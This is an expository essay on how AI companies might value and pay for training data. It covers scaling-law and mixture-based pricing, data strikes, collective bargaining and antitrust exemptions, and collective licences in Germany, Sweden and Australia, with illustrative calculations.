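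A company could also avoid asking about costs. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform that announces a fixed budget and a rule for dividing it, and then lets people decide whether to join. Under one rule, each participant receives

budget × (participant's marginal value / total value)

If contributions have diminishing returns, this rule always has a stable outcome, in which nobody wants to change their decision. When each person's cost is small compared with the budget, the platform gets at least about half the value it could have achieved if it knew everyone's costs. No fixed rule that ignores costs can guarantee more. Dividing the budget by Shapley values may leave no stable outcome, so whichever group participates, somebody would want to join or leave.

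With a budget of 45, the marginal rule pays A and B nothing if both join, so one of them leaves. The other then receives 30 and C receives 15. This saves the cost of a redundant archive, but which one survives may depend on chance. If B joins first, A has nothing to gain by joining, even though A could do the same work for a fifth of the cost. The guarantee of Anagnostides and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, also concerns value to the platform and does not ensure that contributors earn a decent income.

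A buyer may still do better by paying more than it has to. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which AI companies buy training examples from the annotators who write and label them. Suppose a year's examples are worth 10 to the company and cost the annotator 4 to produce. If the company pays 3, it gains 7 in the first year, but the annotator loses 1 and then quits. Paying 5 keeps the annotator working, so the company gains 5 a year and has 10 after two years.

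Under the "fairshare" rule, prices depend on how much each seller's data contributes to the model. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule by training open-source models on mathematics problems, medical diagnosis and physical reasoning. Sellers earned more, good sellers stayed in the market, and buyers got more performance for each dollar. The result is encouraging for annotators, who can bargain by withholding future work, but it offers much less to a novelist, because the company already has their book and can do without the next one.

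### Pricing kinds of data instead of single works

AI companies argue that valuing millions of contributions would cost more than the data is worth. Weyl and Castro Fernandez reply that companies can price each kind of data instead of each contribution, using two sets of figures they already produce when they train a model. Scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with more data and computing power, help show how much of a model's value comes from data. Companies can then divide that amount among their data sources using the data mixture, the proportions in which they blend those sources.

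The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. In the notation of *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), with small letters for two of the constants, it is

L = a/P^α + b/D^β + E

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large P and D became. Researchers estimate a, b, α and β from experiments.

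A simple way to turn this into a share is to compare the effects of 1% more data and 1% more parameters. The extra data would lower the loss by about 1% of β × b/D^β, and the extra parameters would lower it by about 1% of α × a/P^α. Training cost depends roughly on P × D, so 1% more of either costs the same. A company that makes the best use of its computing budget will therefore choose P and D so that the two effects are equal. Data's share is then exactly half, whatever the constants are.

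Suppose a model earns $100 million after other costs, and $50 million of this goes to data. The company has 100 billion tokens of news and 900 billion tokens of social media comments. It trains on all the news four times, for a total of 400 billion tokens, and on 600 billion tokens of comments.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of mixture | Payment | Payment per billion tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
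| News | 100 billion | 40% | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Comments | 900 billion | 60% | $30 million | $33,000 |

A token of news earns six times as much as a token of comments. RadicalxChange adds that such payments would show people what kind of data is worth creating next, as the price of tin does for tin producers. This method doesn't require training a billion models or tracing a sentence back to its author.

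The first step is less reliable than the arithmetic makes it look. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is optimal under the formula, because a small model is cheaper to run. More data then helps less than more parameters would, so data's share drops below half. Under this method, a company that uses more text may owe contributors a smaller proportion of its profits. An economist could also reasonably get a different answer by deducting the cost of processing the extra text or by measuring revenue instead of loss. As *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) notes, laws of this kind measure data only by its size and treat every sample as equal. They can help estimate how much to pay for data in general, but contributors and companies would still have to agree on the method.

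### Whether the mixture reveals value

Dividing the money in proportion to the mixture has a sound economic basis. If a company has chosen its mixture well, one more token of news would help the model exactly as much as one more token of comments. Paying the same price for every token processed would then pay each kind of source at its marginal value, and the total would split in the same proportions as the mixture. The company also spends money to process each token, so if it goes through its news archive four times, it can hardly maintain in negotiations that news is worthless.

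But the value of adding a little more data from a source can be very different from the value of having the source at all. Suppose the repair manuals in the three-source example make up only 5% of the mixture, because the model soon learns everything they contain. If the company paid out the whole 90 by mixture, the manuals would receive 4.5, although their leave-one-out value and Shapley value are both 30. The remaining 85.5 would go to news, and if the company had removed duplicates before training, all of it would go to whichever archive the company kept. Paying by mixture underpays small, irreplaceable sources, which a market would normally reward.

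The best mixture also depends on what the company wants the model to do. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) defines it as the one that minimises loss on a chosen target, such as code or medical questions, for a given model size and amount of training. A developer of programming tools will give poetry a low weight. This is fair enough as a price, since buyers pay for what a good is worth to them, but it doesn't measure what the poetry is worth to anyone else.

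The value of a contributor's data may also depend on the size of the model. In the simpler laws that the survey of data mixing covers, the mixture changes only the floor, E. In more flexible laws, it can change every constant, so the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Poets could then earn less because the company had built a bigger model, even if their poetry hadn't changed.

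Companies also may not use the best mixture of data sources. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) describe trial and error as the standard way to choose a mixture, and offer scaling laws as a more reliable method. As such methods spread, the mixtures companies choose should become better evidence of what additional data from each source is worth.

A source's share of the training mixture may not reflect the amount of work behind it, because training can repeat the same data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports that training can reuse scarce material 15 to 20 times when it is mixed with plenty of other text. A small archive can therefore fill a large part of a mixture. Its owner would be paid more if the contract counted every pass and not only the first.

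A more basic difficulty is that today's mixtures are informative partly because no money depends on them. A company that had to pay according to the mixture would have a reason to use less of the expensive sources and more of whatever it owned or could generate. Some of that is how prices should work. But the company could also relabel its categories, or have one model rewrite the news and train the next on the result, and outsiders would struggle to detect this. In the lawsuit over pirated books, Anthropic asked to keep the breakdown of Claude 1's training data secret. The court made it disclose the percentages of unique tokens, and which of them were for books and academic work, but let it hide the rest because of their "obvious competitive import". The scheme would need auditors with access to figures that companies guard closely.

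Even so, the proposal shifts the debate from whether pricing is possible to which rough estimate to use, and people routinely settle disagreements of that kind. It works best for dividing money between broad classes of material, but it cannot divide the money among the many individual contributors within each class.

### What one book is worth

Companies have argued against paying for individual works on the grounds that they are hard to value. In its dispute with authors, Meta argued that a single book changed a model's benchmark results by at most 0.06%, which was "no different from noise". In a post, Vincent quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the "individual work of most creators isn't valuable enough" to matter.

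Meta was probably right about the book. If anything, 0.06% is too high, because if every book added that much, fewer than 2,000 would raise a model's score from 0% to 100%. A figure that small mostly reflects random variation between tests.

The scaling law shows why removing one book must have a tiny effect. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, the book has 100,000, and β is 0.3. Removing the book raises the data term, b/D^β, by about three parts in a billion, which is too small for any benchmark to detect.

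Removing 99% of the text at once makes the data term almost four times as large, an increase of 298%. Removing the same texts one at a time, and putting each back before removing the next, produces increases that add up to only about 30%. The remaining nine-tenths of the increase is attributable to the contributors jointly and doesn't appear in any individual test. This gap illustrates collective data dependence, and it means Meta's result would be the same whether books as a class were useless or indispensable.

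A price of zero for every book, like a price of zero for both news archives, covers none of the cost of producing them. A defender of Meta could answer that markets pay marginal values all the time, and that water is essential to life but cheap because one more litre matters little. But water users also have to cover the cost of the pipes.

The exhibits in Anthropic's case include an ablation study of books that its own researchers ran. An ablation study compares models trained with and without some part of the data, so this one is a leave-one-out test applied to a whole category. The court also refused to hide an employee's statement that books were better than web content, and the authors' claim that books on mathematics and science improve a model's coding. If that claim is right, part of the value of a coding assistant comes from people who never wrote code, and a scheme that paid only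 programmers would leave them out.

But the class figure does not determine how much each author should get. A company that has agreed on a sum for books could justify paying the same amount per title, as in the Anthropic settlement, or paying per copy sold or per page.

### Who does the measuring

These methods give an advantage to whoever can run the tests. He, Yang and Zhao (2026) argue in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* that the buyer has this advantage. In most markets with hidden quality, such as used cars, the seller knows more. But an AI company can train test models on a dataset to find out how much it helps, while the dataset's owner has only a vague idea.

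A small example shows how the company profits. Half the datasets are worth 20 to the company and half are worth 50. Each owner guesses which kind they hold and has a three-in-four chance of being right. An owner who guesses 20 would have a one-in-four chance of selling at 50, for an expected income of 12.5, so they do better by asking for 20, which guarantees a sale. An owner who guesses 50 does better by asking for 50. The company tests every dataset. A quarter of the datasets worth 50 belong to owners who guessed 20, so the company buys those for 20 and gains 30 on each. A quarter of the datasets worth 20 go unsold because their owners asked for 50.

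In the model of He and colleagues, this cherry-picking happens even if testing is expensive or the sellers are strong bargainers, and it can discourage people from producing data in the long run. They also find that mainly companies trying to build the most capable models pay a premium for good data, and that nearly any data will do for less ambitious models. This fits the market so far, in which specialists earn high fees for new training examples while stock photographs sell for a few cents.

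The argument is consistent with Arrow's view that buyers cannot judge information before they have it, because an AI company may already have a copy. Meta tested the value of books on a pirated collection, and anyone can download the open web. In these cases the company has already run its experiments by the time it talks to the owner. Arrow's paradox still protects the owner of a private archive that no crawler can reach, at least until the company asks for a sample.

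Anthropic's exhibits suggest that He and colleagues are right that AI companies know more than contributors about what data is worth. One exhibit is a "Financial Model for Valuing Tokens from Different Sources", and another calculates the value of a trillion tokens. The US District Court for the Northern District of California let Anthropic black out most of the figures, partly because they revealed how much each source affected its models. The court also sealed an estimate by Ben Zhao, an expert witness for the authors, of how much books help compared with using more computing power to get the same result. A fair licence for books would need a figure close to this one, but an author negotiating with an AI company today cannot look it up.

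Contributors would be better off if someone other than the buyer tested how much their data improved a model. Vincent proposes that a consortium of publicly funded AI laboratories appraise data. The laboratories would be training models anyway, could publish how much each kind of source added, and would have no profit motive to understate the figures. Their appraisals might not match the value of the same data to Anthropic or Google, whose models are larger and serve other purposes, but they would still give sellers a better estimate than guessing.

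Some organisations already offer payment by contribution, but mostly where software can record the contribution. On its *fair pay* page, the RSL Collective promises royalties for responses generated with a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as Claude), as well as for answers that draw on retrieved pages. Sag argues that no reliable technology can trace which works influenced a model's answer, so a collective modelled on music royalties would mostly pay large rightsholders that already have deals. He thinks such a collective would work more like a tax than any existing form of collective licensing.

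Sag's objection is strong against royalties per answer and weaker against Weyl and Castro Fernandez, whose method is based on what went into training. It is strong again when the money for a whole class has to be divided among individual people. A scheme must then either use crude rules, as the Anthropic settlement did, or pay for measurements that may cost more than the money being distributed.

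As of 2026, according to RadicalxChange, no AI company had built or publicly suggested what the 2021 memo proposed. It says this is because no company can afford to share its profits with contributors while competitors train on the same material for free. Amodei had raised the same worry, that "collective action problems or blunt government action" might get in the way. Companies pay well for data their rivals can't just take, so the explanation applies mainly to text already on the open web. With better measurement, a willing company would know what to pay for that text, but its competitors still wouldn't have to pay.

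## Collective bargaining with AI companies

If contributors negotiated as a group and asked every AI company to pay, no company would lose out to competitors that took the same text for free. Vincent and colleagues want producers of information, such as journalists, researchers and artists, to appoint representatives to negotiate for them. The talks would cover pay, what a company may use the data for, and what it has to report about that use.

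The argument starts from the familiar point that competition pushes the price of easily copied information towards zero. Producers have made a living from information because competition was limited by frictions such as intellectual property rights and the difficulty of getting insights out of a mass of material. For example, an analyst could sell a report on public company filings because few people had time to read the filings. When printing, broadcasting and the internet made copying cheaper, lawmakers often strengthened intellectual property rights to compensate.

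AI weakens both frictions. A model can go through the filings in minutes, and it can pass on a book's facts and ideas, which copyright does not protect, without repeating its sentences. Vincent and colleagues expect producers to fall back on secrecy, government funding or market power. A dominant firm can still profit from research by keeping the results to itself, so more research would serve such firms and less would reach the public. Volunteers might also stop contributing to open science and free software if they saw that their work mainly strengthened private companies.

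At the extreme, they foresee a "capital singularity", in which one or a few owners hold most of the world's money, information and market power. This is speculative because it assumes that merging always pays. The milder prediction, that people will have less reason to publish, does not depend on that assumption and is supported by the loss of visitors at news sites and Wikipedia.

Collective bargaining would restructure the market for information without replacing it. At present, information is either private or open to everyone. Representatives could instead hold it and release it to particular buyers on particular terms. People who know their own circumstances would still negotiate prices, as Hayek wanted, rather than have a planner set them. Sellers would be fewer and stronger, to match the small number of buyers.

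Vincent and colleagues consider regulation and open models as alternatives to collective bargaining and find both insufficient. AI companies have the political influence to weaken regulation, laws adapt slowly, and governments would have to coordinate across borders. Restricting some uses of AI also doesn't give anyone a reason to produce new information, such as reporting on a town council. Open models would spread power more widely, but the best private models may stay ahead of them, and making money from any model takes capital. In an essay for RadicalxChange, co-author Matt Prewitt adds that a state has little leverage over leading models it does not control, but if it gains control of them, it may escape the control of its own citizens.

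Some of these problems also apply to collective bargaining, because it needs help from governments, mainly an exemption from antitrust law, and lobbyists who can block a regulation can also block an exemption. But passing an exemption is a single act, which is less work for a legislature than supervising a fast-moving industry for years.

### What a sole buyer does to original work

*Market Design for AI* presents a model in which individual bargaining fails even if the law protects every work and deals cost nothing to make. A creator puts effort h into a work at a cost of ch²/2, so each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. A single AI company offers a price p per unit of effort, which it can measure through the quality of the result. The creator chooses h to maximise ph − ch²/2, which gives h = p/c. The company must therefore offer a price of ch to obtain effort h, and it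 pays ch² in total.

Consider an original creator, whose work overlaps with nobody else's. Each unit of effort adds 1 to the value of the AI model, however much the creator has already done. The company maximises

h − ch²

and stops where 1 − 2ch = 0, at h = 1/(2c). For society as a whole, the payment only moves money from one party to another, and the real cost is the creator's effort. The best outcome maximises

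h − ch²/2

and lies where 1 − ch = 0, at h = 1/c. The original creator therefore works at half the best level. The company could get more effort by raising its price, but it would have to pay the higher price for every unit, including those it could have had for less.

The result is different when creators' works resemble one another, because each addition is worth less when similar material is already plentiful. In a very large market of such creators, one more unit of effort is worth about k/h², where k is a constant. The best level of effort, h, is where this value equals the creator's cost of an extra unit, k/h² = ch, so h³ = k/c. The company stops where the value equals the extra payment, k/h² = 2ch, so h³ = k/(2c). The company's level is therefore 1/∛2, or about 0.79, times the best level.

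The following figures use c = 0.1 and k = 0.8.

| Creator | Best effort | Effort under a sole buyer | Ratio | Price the buyer pays per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One of many similar creators | 2 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

The "originality penalty" is the difference between the two ratios. Original creators still earn a higher price per unit of effort, but they lose a larger share of the work that would have been worth doing. Similar creators lose less because society needed little extra effort from them.

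The economic model has a single buyer, while in reality several companies build leading AI models. Adding buyers might not solve the problem, since they can all use the same text and each would prefer that the others pay for the effort of creating it. Money is also the only motive in the model, so nobody creates anything at a price of zero. Wikipedia's volunteers show that this is too pessimistic.

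A second version of the model follows the market over time and leads to what the paper calls the "curse of precision". As the AI model improves, ordinary creators rely on it more in their own writing. Their work becomes more alike, so each new piece improves the next AI model less, and the company lowers its price. The company offers everyone the same price because it cannot tell original work from derivative work when it buys in bulk. Original creators often have better-paid alternatives, so they leave the market.

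Derivative work cannot replace them in any quantity. If the original creators have all gone and the others write without limit, the model's precision K, a measure of how accurate its answers are, settles where

K = 1 / ((σ² + λK)β²)

Here σ² is the spread of the trend or bias that the remaining creators share, β is how closely they follow it, and λ is how much a better model adds to it. If σ² and β are both 1 and λ = 0 because creators do not use AI, precision can reach 1. If λ = 2, precision cannot exceed 0.5, however much they write.

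This result depends on the company paying every creator the same price. By the paper's own account, original creators would not leave if the company could pay them more than the others. AI companies already pay more for specialists they hire to produce training data. The curse is most plausible for text that companies buy or collect in bulk from the web.

### A negotiator with two kinds of payment

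The paper's remedy is an intermediary that negotiates with the AI company for all creators at once. If the intermediary demands 1 per unit, the price that leads an original creator to put in the best amount of effort, the creator does 10 units of work and earns 10. The work is worth only 10 to the company, so the company has no reason to buy it. The intermediary solves this by adding a payment that does not depend on effort.

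| Arrangement | Effort | Company pays | Company's gain | Creator's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company sets the price | 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Price of 1 per unit | 10 | 10.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Price of 1 per unit, less a fixed 2.50 | 10 | 7.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The last row assumes that the two sides have equal bargaining power, that neither has another deal available and that the intermediary costs nothing to run. The creator still earns 1 for each additional unit and so still does all 10. The fixed deduction only divides the gain. A company could offer such a two-part deal on its own, but it would set the deduction at 5 and leave the creator with nothing.

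When many creators produce similar work, the fixed payment goes the other way, from the company to the creators. One more report on the same event adds little value, so the price per unit is low, but the reports are valuable together, so the company also pays a lump sum. Such a payment could compensate the owners of the two near-duplicate news archives for the 60 that a model loses without both. The intermediary divides the creators' gains using a variant of the Shapley value, which adds up what each person contributes as everyone's effort hypothetically rises together from zero to the best level.

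The calculation requires the intermediary to know how original each creator is, what effort costs them and what they could earn elsewhere. It also assumes the intermediary is loyal to the creators. A real one might favour its largest members or its own staff, so some proposals place data with trustees who have legal duties to contributors.

Hayek's objection to planning applies here as well, because an intermediary needs market prices to judge what writing is worth. For now, it can look at what readers pay for newspapers and novels, but it will have no outside price to use if AI companies become the main customers for new writing. In the model, the intermediary's bargaining power is a number that the modeller chooses, whereas in practice it depends on how much an AI company would lose if the talks failed.

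### Whether withholding data hurts

The idea of a "data strike", in which people withhold or delete their data to put pressure on a company, is older than ChatGPT. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against film recommendation software, using one dataset of a million ratings and another of 20 million. In each simulated strike, some users deleted their ratings but kept using the service.

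When 30% of users struck, the service lost half the benefit of personalised recommendations on the smaller collection and 37% on the larger one. A strike by 37.5% of users on the smaller collection reduced the software's performance to that of a method from 1999. Most of the damage fell on the strikers, because the software no longer had their data to tailor recommendations to them. A novelist who withdraws a book from training still gets good answers from a chatbot, so the relevant figure for AI training is the harm to everybody else. Users who did not strike lost 25% of the benefit on the smaller collection and only 4% on the larger one, where the remaining ratings already covered most tastes.

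Strikes were more effective against a narrow target. When half of the horror fans struck, recommendations for the other half worsened about seven times as much as those for everyone else. Boycotts, in which people left the service altogether, did far more damage than strikes, so contributors who are also paying customers may have more influence by cancelling subscriptions than by withholding text. Recruiting enough people is a problem for both tactics. Thirty percent of Netflix's users came to about 55 million people, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*.

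A strike also does not undo a company's past use of data. *Data Leverage* (2020) says a strike's success depends on whether the law can force companies to retrain or delete models built on withdrawn data. Without such a law, strikers can only withhold new data.

Thousands of websites now tell AI crawlers to stay away. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measured how complying affects a language model's performance. It compared a model trained on a large collection of educational web pages with one trained on the same collection without the sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which left 8% less text. Averaged over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full collection scored 42.5% and the other 42.8%, a difference well within chance. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave a score of 42.6%.

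One reason is that other websites repeat what publishers write. Removing the blocked sites only reduced the share of documents that had a long passage in common with the *New York Times* from 0.35% to 0.27%. The publishers were like news archive A, which a buyer doesn't need as long as it has B.

Medicine was an exception. When Fan and colleagues added the blocked medical sites back late in training, scores rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on a set of biomedical questions and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set about public health and science. Models trained without any blocked sites were also worse at handling facts from tables and lists and at detecting claims altered to mislead, and slightly worse at recalling what the *New York Times* had reported.

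These models had only 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and a larger model might lose more because it can absorb rarer facts. The tests also did not cover current news, which a system has to retrieve and a publisher can still withhold. Even so, the experiment weakens the case for a general strike over training data. If hundreds of publishers withheld their work together, the company's models might not get noticeably worse, provided that enough of the material remained available elsewhere.

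Blocking works only if crawlers respect it. In September 2026, some 300 publishers lobbied the US Congress for the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would impose fines of up to $53,000 per violation on AI crawlers that hide their identity (Stan, 2026, *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress*). The fines would make it harder for AI companies to secretly crawl publishers' sites during a strike, but would not stop them from collecting copies of the same work from sites that allow crawlers.

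### Text from machines and learning by trial and error

AI companies can also make some of their own training data, often by having a model rewrite existing documents as, for instance, tutorials, tables or lists of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested how far this can stretch a limited supply of human text. They started with only 5 billion tokens. When they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on this text repeatedly, it got worse after the third pass. They then had a model of the same size, trained on the same text, rewrite the documents. Models trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites beat those trained only on the originals, at every size tested.

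A company that has one good collection may therefore need fewer others. In a second experiment, natural text was plentiful and an outside model did the rewriting. For general web text, the estimated best share of rewrites rose from under 10% to 32% as the computing budget grew. For mathematics and code, the estimate reached 100%. But the outside model had trained on specialised collections of mathematics and code, so human work still reached the new model indirectly. Rewriting also needs human documents to start from, so it weakens the claim of the first supplier much less than that of the thousandth supplier of similar text.

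Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, also reduces the need for human examples. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The method works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and it can produce solutions that nobody has written down. Companies usually apply it to models that have already learned from human text, but the skill the models gain at this stage depends little on any additional writer's work.

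AI companies can't use either method to learn what a council decided last night or how patients responded to a new drug. Contributors therefore have little leverage over training if their text is old and widely copied, and more if they have new facts and records that nobody else holds.

Prewitt reaches a similar conclusion in his essay for RadicalxChange. He doubts that specialised data will be critical to the best general models, and suggests that contributors use it to make smaller models competitive in particular fields. In one of his thought experiments, the public hospitals of a medium-sized country place all their medical records with an intermediary that answers to the citizens. The intermediary builds a leading medical AI while protecting patients' privacy, and the country shares in the profits. Being able to build its own model strengthens an organisation's bargaining position, even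 if it eventually sells its data, because it has an alternative to selling.

### Farmers, musicians and antitrust law

In the United States, contributors who organise may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal without asking whether the price was fair. The people involved can go to prison, and anyone they overcharged can sue for three times the loss. Jointly refusing to sell until the price goes up also counts as price-fixing. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more, although the city was in effect their only buyer.

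Employees are in a better position because Congress has exempted their unions from antitrust law. Once most workers in a unit vote for a union, it negotiates for all of them, and the employer has to bargain in good faith. No worker can leave and undercut the rest, which is what broke up the alliance of A and B. The 2023 Hollywood strike was partly about the use of actors' recordings to make AI replicas. But novelists, independent musicians and website owners are usually separate businesses, so the exemption does not cover them.

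Jonker argues in *Is Data Labor?* that the law should consider contributors' bargaining position rather than whether their activity feels like work. Labour law exists largely because workers bargain from a weak position, and people who supply data to platforms are in a similar one, even though posting a photograph or using a search engine hardly resembles an ordinary job. On this view, a "data union" would need protections like those of a trade union even if its members never think of themselves as workers.

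American farmers, who are also independent businesses, have had an antitrust exemption since 1922. The Capper-Volstead Act lets them process and market their products together and agree on prices through a cooperative. The cooperative must operate for its members' mutual benefit, get most of what it sells from them, and either give each member one vote or limit dividends to 8% a year. Only producers may belong, and in 1978 the Supreme Court refused the exemption to a chicken marketing association because some of its members raised no chickens. If a cooperative uses its power to raise prices unduly, the Secretary of Agriculture can order it to stop.

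Laws like this are part of the market structure that Anthropic's Andy Jones pointed to when he compared data to farming. The comparison is limited because an AI company keeps the text it already has, whereas a dairy runs out of milk within days if its suppliers withhold it.

*Market Design for AI* says that intermediaries for AI data will probably need an exemption as well, and Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare a "safe harbor" for joint bargaining. They also see a role for the states. Under a 1943 Supreme Court decision about California raisins, federal antitrust law does not apply to restrictions that a state itself adopts, so a state could set up and supervise a bargaining scheme for its writers.

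The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), published in March, recommends that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate payment from AI companies collectively without antitrust liability. It adds that such a law should not address whether or when AI companies need a licence. The administration believes that training on copyrighted works is lawful, but wants the courts to decide. If the courts agree, creators might gain the right to negotiate together over works that companies could train on without permission. Creators could still charge for access to new or private material. The framework also asks Congress to override state laws that burden AI development, which might rule out bargaining schemes run by states.

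The *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026*, which Representative Deborah Ross and three colleagues introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 10 June, would allow independent musicians and songwriters to negotiate collectively with large streaming platforms and with any company that develops or deploys generative AI. It would also let them collectively refuse to license their music, which would make a strike legal. The bill's stated justification is that a platform can usually ignore a musician who declines its terms, because losing one artist's work does not threaten the platform's appeal.

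To qualify, musicians must own copyrights and either have earned less than $1 million from licensing them in the previous year or count as a small business. Negotiations must cover more than price and must not discriminate between creators in similar situations. Unlike labour law, the bill does not oblige the other side to negotiate, and it does not keep members from making separate deals.

The bill also has a drafting problem. One condition limits the negotiations to independent creators and large streaming platforms. Read literally, this excludes the AI companies that the bill covers elsewhere, as well as any professional negotiator the musicians might want to hire. Congress could easily correct this, but as written the bill might not protect the negotiations it is meant to allow.

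Houghton (2026), in *Indie Artists May Soon Negotiate Directly with AI, Streamers*, names the Recording Academy and A2IM, an association of independent record labels, among the bill's supporters. Ross introduced an earlier version, *H. R. 8994* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in May. Legilist's tracking page for that version, *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (2026), lists no progress after its referral to the Judiciary Committee. Both versions will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, thinks the next Congress might take up AI copyright more broadly.

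### Large publishers and small developers

Edward Longe of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects the White House's recommendation on collective licensing. In *The White House Got AI Right. Congress Could Still Get It Wrong*, Longe (2026) warns of a "government-blessed negotiating bloc" that would decide who may train on what, and at what price. He expects the gains to go to the publishers and platforms that hold rights in bulk rather than to individual writers and photographers. Reddit's volunteers received none of its licensing income, which shows that this can happen.

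Supporters can reply that the largest publishers do not need a bloc. News Corp negotiated its deal with OpenAI alone, while most local newspapers have no such deal, so permission to bargain jointly should help small producers most. The version of the proposal that Vincent and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference is specifically for small and medium-sized producers. The musicians' bill has an income limit, and a law modelled on Capper-Volstead could admit only people who create the material and give each of them one vote.

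These limits answer Longe's objection but weaken the group. If large publishers stay outside, an AI company can license their archives and do without everyone else's. If they join, the group can withhold much more material, but the publishers will want influence in proportion to what they contribute. A group limited to small producers is most likely to succeed when its members hold something the large publishers lack, such as local reporting or recordings in a minority language.

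The other worry is that licensing costs would fall hardest on small AI developers. Suppose a group offers its collection for a fixed fee of 40. A large company that gains 60 from the data will pay, but a start-up that gains 10 will not. Because data is nonrival, the group could have licensed it to the start-up for 5 at no cost to anyone, and both would have been better off. The fixed fee works well in the model with one buyer, but it becomes a barrier for small developers when buyers differ in size.

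The group could instead charge a share of revenue, or charge only the largest companies. Vincent and colleagues suggest licences that are free for everyone except market leaders, with a threshold like the one the European Union uses to define very large online platforms. A single agreement with a group would also save a start-up from negotiating with thousands of owners. The musicians' bill does not require any such concession to small companies. Its threshold of $100 million in annual music revenue applies to streaming platforms, but musicians could jointly refuse to license AI companies of any size.

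A successful group might also charge everyone too much. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that collective action could create a "labor cartel", which would also be unhealthy for markets. The Secretary of Agriculture can act against farmers' cooperatives that raise prices unduly, but the musicians' bill gives no official a similar power. Adding that power would mean asking a public body to judge what price is fair, as some countries already do when they license music or news for a whole sector.

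## Licences set for a whole sector in music, news and Indian copyright law

A café that plays recorded music pays a collecting society instead of negotiating with every songwriter. The society licenses many people's works at a common rate and divides the income among them. Music societies in Germany and Sweden now offer AI companies licences of this kind, which the companies can decline. Governments can give companies less choice. Australia charges large platforms that do not make deals with news publishers, and an Indian government committee wants to let AI companies train on any work they can lawfully access, at a price that would be set by a public body.

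### Tariffs for AI music

The German collecting society GEMA introduced its AI licence in September 2024. GEMA's *Two components* describes two charges. The provider of an AI music service pays 30% of the service's net income, including subscription fees. Businesses that later make money from the generated music, such as by playing it in shops or putting it on a streaming platform, also pay. GEMA wants songwriters to receive at least as much from this later use as they would if people had written the music.

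Under the percentage alone, a service with €10 million in net income would owe €3 million. A service that gave away millions of songs to attract users would owe nothing, although its songs could still take work from human composers. There is also a minimum royalty, based on how much music the service produces.

The licence applies to every provider operating in Germany, wherever it trained its model. GEMA justifies this with research suggesting that training data remains embedded in the finished model. However, a tariff cannot create a duty to pay, so if the courts decide that a provider needs no permission, the provider can ignore it. In its description, GEMA does not name any company that has signed.

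Other sectors could not simply copy the 30% rate. A song generator is trained mainly on music, but a chatbot is trained on books, news, code and pictures. If four societies each asked for 30% of the chatbot's income, the total would be 120%. Even a music service may need separate permission from record companies, which own recordings rather than songs.

Sweden's STIM licensed its first AI company in September 2025: Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make cover versions and AI-generated songs. STIM has more than 100,000 members, but according to RouteNote the licence includes only those who opt in. The pilot covers a limited number of works. In its announcement, reproduced in CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, STIM promises royalties on both training and the use of the resulting songs but gives no percentages.

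STIM requires its licensees to use independent software that traces each generated song back to the works that influenced it. Its preferred supplier is Sureel. Sag doubts that any technology can do this reliably for AI models in general. A small catalogue should make the task easier, but the announcement includes no test of how often the software credits the right songwriter.

Both societies save an AI company from negotiating with thousands of people, and STIM's members keep their individual right to refuse. But the company can also refuse a licence, as it can with the RSL Collective. It has little need for STIM's Swedish catalogue if its song generator can learn the conventions of pop from other catalogues.

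### Australia's threat of arbitration

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, passed in 2021, was meant to deter platforms from refusing to bargain with news publishers. It let a minister "designate" a platform such as Google or Facebook, which would then have to negotiate with publishers. If the talks failed, the case would go to final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a sum and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Suppose the platform offers 5, the publisher demands 50, and the arbitrator thinks 20 would be fair. The platform wins because its offer is closer. The publisher would have won by demanding 30, so both sides have a reason to be moderate.

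The threat of designation worked even though the minister designated nobody during the code's first year. Google and Meta signed more than 30 agreements in that time, and the review in Australian Treasury's *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* judged that these were highly unlikely to have happened without the code. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) puts the eventual total at about 36, including one agreement that covered 24 small publishers.

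The prices stayed secret, and Crikey (2022), a news site whose owner had signed such deals, reported that this made the code's full effect hard to judge. The competition regulator could not routinely see the terms either, and the Australian Treasury (2022) recommended that the government consider whether the regulator could use its powers to demand information to obtain them. The best public guide to the total is the target ministers set when they designed the code's successor. They aimed for roughly the same amount, which the government now puts at A$200 million to A$250 million a year.

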